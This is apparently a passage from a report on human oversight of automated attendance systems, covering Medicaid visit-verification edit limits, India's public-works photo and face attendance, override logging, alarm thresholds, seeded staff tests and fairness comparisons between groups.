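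Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for care in patients' homes. Care workers must clock in and out of each visit electronically, for example with a phone app that records their location. Officials call this electronic visit verification (EVV). The *Electronic Visit Verification Policy Handbook* (2026) from Texas's health commission (HHSC) cites a federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, among its legal bases. If a worker forgets to clock in or the app fails, the care agency can enter the missing details by hand, but many states limit how often.

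Michigan's health department expects at least 85% of an agency's verified visits each quarter to have no manual edits. Changed clock-in times and missing location coordinates from the app both count as edits (MDHHS, 2026). Pennsylvania has applied the same 85% rule since January 2025, and the insurer Highmark Wholecare told agencies to expect enforcement in 2026 (*2026 EVV Compliance Enforcement for Home Health Providers*, 2025).

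Texas HHSC's *12000, Usage* (2026) says the organisations paying for care count manual entries and rejected visits each quarter. A software vendor, myEZcare (2026), puts the Texas minimum at 80% and says agencies below it face formal corrective action plans. Another vendor, Vertex Systems (2026), reports that Illinois requires 75% and may refer agencies that fall short to its inspector general.

Missouri has a stricter rule. Since 1 April 2026, it has refused to pay for any visit without a matching electronic record, according to slides from the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association.

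An honest agency can use up a 15% allowance through equipment failures alone. A visit needs no edit only if both the clock-in and the clock-out succeed. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the share of visits without an edit is (1 − *p*)². That share falls to 85% when *p* is 7.8%, so an agency whose workers lose their signal at one in twelve clock-ins and clock-outs would exceed the limit.

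Small agencies can also exceed the limit by chance. Suppose 10% of visits need an edit, which is within the limit. An agency with 40 visits in a quarter is allowed six edits but will need seven or more in about one quarter out of ten. An agency with 2,000 visits will almost never exceed the limit. A regulator could avoid many of these chance breaches by judging small agencies on a full year of visits.

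### Photographs and faces on India's public works

India's rural employment scheme pays people for work such as digging ponds and building roads. Supervisors used to photograph the workers as a group in the morning and afternoon with an app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS). By August 2025, the app had recorded 95% of that financial year's attendance, according to a government answer (Parliament of India, 2025).

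A month earlier, the rural development ministry had told the states that some people were abusing the app by uploading irrelevant pictures or photographs of other photographs. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* reports that others deleted and reinstalled the app to avoid its restrictions on the afternoon picture. The ministry proposed that officials verify every photograph and attendance record.

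The exam-preparation sites 99Notes, in *MGNREGS digital attendance system being manipulated, Centre tells States*, and SuperKalam summarise the directive of 8 July 2025. It required village officials to check everything and higher officials to check samples of 20% at block level, 10% at district level and 5% at state level. It also let officials edit the attendance roll before preparing the wage bill, which previously only the district's top administrator could allow.

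If a village official is part of the fraud, only the higher levels can catch it. If those levels independently check 20%, 10% and 5% of photographs, the chance that at least one of them checks a given photograph is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 32%. If someone submits a false photograph every day for six days, the chance that at least one is checked is about 90%. If each official who checks a false photograph recognises it only half the time, the chance of detection over the six days falls to about 66%. This is still a real deterrent if officials have time to look properly.

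The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay* argues that they do not. Officials had to verify hundreds of photographs a day and keep them for a year, and the ministry provided no extra staff. People with that workload will probably start approving pictures without looking, like receptionists watching a reliable camera. Mainstream Weekly's *NREGA Sangharsh Morcha demands NMMS App be revoked, social audits be strengthened* (2025) reports that a workers' campaign wanted the ministry to scrap the app and instead strengthen social audits, in which local people compare the official records with what they know.

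The ministry has since moved from group photographs to individual face checks, which began in March 2026. DT Next's editorial *VB-G RAM G may need course correction*, which uses the name of the scheme's successor, says the group photographs had worked well against fake attendance. That is hard to reconcile with what the ministry reported in 2025. In Chhattisgarh, only workers who have completed an electronic identity check can go on the attendance roll, according to ETV Bharat.

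Daily Excelsior's *Chouhan launches upgraded NMMS app to curb fake attendance* (2026) describes the current rules, which include an exception for elderly workers, people with disabilities and anyone with device problems. Since October, supervisors have also been able to record attendance offline and upload it later. Software flags suspicious or repeated photographs, and officials withhold the wage list until someone verifies the flagged entries. Engineers measure the completed work separately, which gives the ministry a check on wages that doesn't depend on the app.

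About 400 million of the nearly 460 million days of work since 1 July went through the face check. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of those, it flagged 400,000 days that people had actually worked. A flag can also delay pay for everyone on the same wage list, so officials need a deadline for clearing flags.

### Who pays for a strict limit

Unlimited exemptions made the penalties meaningless in Rajasthan, which is an argument for strict limits. But a limit on overrides does not reduce how often the machine fails. Once a site reaches its limit, the person whose attendance is missing usually suffers the consequences of each further failure.

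In Kangra district, in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, some labourers reached their worksite on time in 2026 but lost a day's work. The attendance app could not scan their faces, and they went home because they feared working unpaid. Amar Ujala's *Kangra News* (2026) quotes an official who said that only remote places with poor reception had this problem. The offline option that the ministry announced the next month may help in such places.

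Staff can also have their attendance rejected because of other people's clerical errors. The New Indian Express' *NMC once again asks medical colleges to mandatorily update NMR* reports that some college officials entered wrong registration numbers in a national biometric attendance system for teachers at India's medical colleges. The regulator warned that the system would reject attendance records for anyone with a missing or incorrect number. Under a strict cap on corrections, a college with many such mistakes would be unable to correct the records of all the teachers wrongly rejected.

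Limits on overrides would be fairer if they counted only the ones people can avoid. A worker who forgets to clock in every Friday needs a reminder and eventually a warning, but a worker in a basement flat without reception needs another way to clock in. Texas is cutting back one such method, an alternative clock-in device, partly to save money and strengthen the programme's integrity (Texas HHSC, 2025). Removing the device from a client's home where nothing else works will produce more manual entries.

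Agencies also need evidence of equipment failures, because they could claim failures that never happened. From September 2007, the Rajasthan programme required a nurse with a broken machine to hand it in at an office near her post and collect it within three days. Staff could then see whether it was broken, and she could no longer avoid monitoring by staying away.

### What to record

A useful log entry lets someone who wasn't there work out what the machine did, what staff did, and whether they had good grounds.

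| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Original result | East door, 8:52, no match, score 66 against a threshold of 70 |
| Change | From absent to present since 8:52 |
| Reason | Old enrolment photograph |
| Evidence | Driving licence seen, identity confirmed by team leader on the phone |
| Person checked | Priya N., employee 4127 |
| Decided by | D. Costa, reception |
| Time of decision | 8:57 |

The software can fill in the original result, the time and the name of the logged-in staff member. Staff can complete the other fields in perhaps 20 seconds if they choose the reason from a short list. "Machine problem" is too vague an option because it covers a dead camera, a lost connection and a failure to recognise someone, which need different fixes.

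Staff should use the evidence field to record something that another person can check later. In Rajasthan, an official could have checked a claimed meeting against the list of meetings, but nobody could verify an afternoon of survey work. Staff should record which document they saw without attaching a copy, since a log full of passport scans would create a new risk.

Staff also need to record refusals they upheld. Otherwise nobody can tell from the log whether they let in everyone who came to the desk. Nobody who makes overrides should be able to delete an entry. If a receptionist picks the wrong person, she adds a second entry that reverses the first.

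### When a second approver is worth the delay

Requiring a second approver delays every override and helps only when the first decision was wrong and the approver notices. Suppose 2% of overrides are wrong, the approver catches half of those, and each approval takes seven minutes of staff and waiting time. Preventing one wrong override then takes 100 approvals, or 700 minutes. A second approval is worthwhile only if a wrong override does more damage than losing nearly 12 hours of that time.

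By that measure, correcting a pupil's mark in the morning register doesn't need a second approver, and correcting a single day's attendance at work usually doesn't either. A change to three weeks of past attendance, a new enrolment photograph or access to a drug store may well need one. For pay corrections, the second check can come afterwards, so the worker gets the money on time and an auditor reviews a sample the following week.

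People should never be able to approve changes to their own attendance, as doctors in Karnataka could. The approver also needs to be free to refuse. Karnataka's sub-district officers were second approvers in name, but they were responsible for keeping clinics running and approved nearly everything. A payroll auditor from another department would have less to lose by refusing.

### Alarm limits for unusual days

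A site can investigate days with an unusual number of overrides without capping how many staff can make. The site in the worked example has 950 arrivals a day. If staff override the machine for 3% of them, the site averages 950 × 0.03 = 28.5 overrides a day. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is √(950 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5.3. Three standard deviations either side of the average gives limits of about 12.7 and 44.3, so the site should investigate days with 12 or fewer overrides, or 45 or more.

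On these assumptions, a normal day's count falls outside the limits about once in 400 days, so staff will deal with few false alarms. If the true rate doubles to 6%, the count will pass the upper limit on about 95% of days. If it rises only from 3% to 4%, the alarm will go off on about one day in seven. A small rise like this is easier to detect in weekly totals. Five days bring 4,750 arrivals and an average of 142.5 overrides, with limits of 107 or fewer and 178 or more. At a true rate of 4%, the total would pass the upper limit in about 82% of weeks.

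Because failures cluster, real counts will vary more than the formula assumes. The site should compare the limits with a month or two of its own records and widen them if ordinary bad weather keeps setting off the alarm. It should not use a month in which staff were already granting bad overrides, because those would then count as normal.

Overrides may be low because the system works well or because people go unrecorded when it fails. The nine Indian states that record 100% of attendance through the public-works app may have excellent reception and well-trained supervisors, or workers there may be going home unrecorded, as they did in Kangra. A site can investigate the cause by comparing the number of overrides with the number of people the machine refused.

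| Machine refusals | Overrides | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low | Staff turn people away, or let them in without recording it | Watch the desk for a morning |
| Low | Low | The camera has improved, or somebody has loosened the threshold | Look up recent changes to the settings |
| Low | Normal | Staff add people who never tried to check in | Compare the additions with a headcount |
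| High | High | Bad light, a dirty camera or a faulty update | Compare the doors |
| High | Low | The desk can't cope, and people give up | Count the queue |

The second row can hide a serious problem, because the strangers whom a looser threshold lets in don't appear in the override log.

The site also needs to decide who receives the alarm. In Udaipur, the graphs of rising exemptions went to the official whose department was granting them, and the exemptions continued.

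### Testing staff with known errors

The override log shows only the errors that staff acted on, not the ones they missed. In a seeded test, the site creates an error on purpose and sees whether staff catch it. For example, a volunteer tries to enter with a colleague's card, or the software adds a photograph of the wrong person to the list of matches that staff review.

Staff who catch every error in a set of tests may still miss some in practice. If their true miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that they miss none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest miss rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect result.

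| Tests without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

With no misses in 60 tests, the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%. A site running one test per working day needs 12 weeks to complete 60 tests. One miss would raise the bound to about 8%, and three would raise it to about 12%. These bounds apply to the team as a whole. If six people took ten tests each and missed none, the upper bound on each person's miss rate would be 26%.

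The test cases also have to be as hard to spot as real errors. In the live test at the Sydney passport office, officers accepted 14% of the photographs of somebody else. Someone with that miss rate would have about one chance in 8,500 of catching all 60 mismatches in a test with 60. If all the entrance staff get perfect scores, the tests may be too easy. A site can make them harder by using pairs of enrolled people whom its software confuses.

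Some tests should involve legitimate users whom the machine has refused, because otherwise a guard could pass every test by turning everyone away. The site can also test the override itself, for instance by having a volunteer ask the receptionist to mark an absent friend as present.

Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. A supervisor nearby has to be ready to stop a test before the volunteer enters a restricted area or an argument starts, and to remove the false entry before it affects anyone's pay. Improving the screen, the lighting or the training after a miss is better than punishing the person who made it. If staff lose pay over a single miss, they may protect themselves by refusing anyone who looks slightly different from their photograph.

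### Showing that oversight works

To find out whether its staff make the attendance record more accurate, a site can check a random sample of entries against what really happened, for example through an unannounced roll call by someone who knows the people. It may not be able to tell this from a complete log and good test results.

Suppose an auditor checks 500 entries and finds that the machine got 15 of them wrong. Staff corrected 11 of those but also changed two correct entries to wrong ones. Overrides therefore reduced the errors from 15 to six, four that staff missed and two that they introduced. The auditor could not have worked this out from the number of overrides alone, which was 13.

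Attendance is easier to audit than many other decisions, because a person either was or wasn't there. Langer and colleagues point out that other kinds of oversight may have no clear right answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. A site can guard against this by writing down its target before the audit, such as "staff correct at least 80% of the machine's errors and introduce no more than one new error per 500 entries".

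It is harder to say how often to repeat the test, and Langer and colleagues leave this open. New software can produce different false matches from the old version, so 60 successful tests from last year are weak evidence of how staff will do after an update. A new team at the desk is also a good reason to retest. A full study would be excessive for a small school, but one unannounced roll call per class each term is manageable and would catch large errors.

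### Comparing groups of people

An average may not show that the machine or the staff treat one group worse than another. In this invented example, Groups A and B use the same entrance for 20 days, and everyone in both groups is entitled to enter.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| Refused by the machine | 280 (2%) | 280 (5.6%) |
| Let in by staff | 266 | 224 |
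| Overrides per arrival | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Overrides per refusal | 95% | 80% |
| Turned away | 14 (0.1%) | 56 (1.1%) |

The machine refuses people in Group B nearly three times as often, and staff are less willing to believe them, so they are 11 times as likely to be turned away. A manager who looked only at overrides per arrival might still think that staff were too lenient with Group B. An equal cap on overrides for both groups would make the disparity worse.

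Langer and colleagues note that definitions of fairness can conflict, as they do in this example. Because the machine refuses Group B more often, overriding it for the same share of arrivals in both groups means overriding a smaller share of Group B's refusals. It is most useful to compare how often staff still turn away people in each group who are entitled to enter.

In practice, some of the refused people are strangers, and one group may include more of them. A lower override rate for one group is therefore a reason to review a sample of cases from each group before accusing staff of bias. The comparison also needs enough refusals. On a single day, each group in the example would have about 14, so a difference of two or three overrides could easily be chance. Even 20 days of data may be less informative than they seem if the same few people are refused every morning.

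The site can start such comparisons with information it already has, such as age, department, shift and the date of the enrolment photograph. If night-shift workers are turned away more often, the cause may be the lighting at the door or a guard who doesn't know them. To compare by ethnicity or disability, the site can run a separate test with volunteers, which keeps this information out of the daily log.
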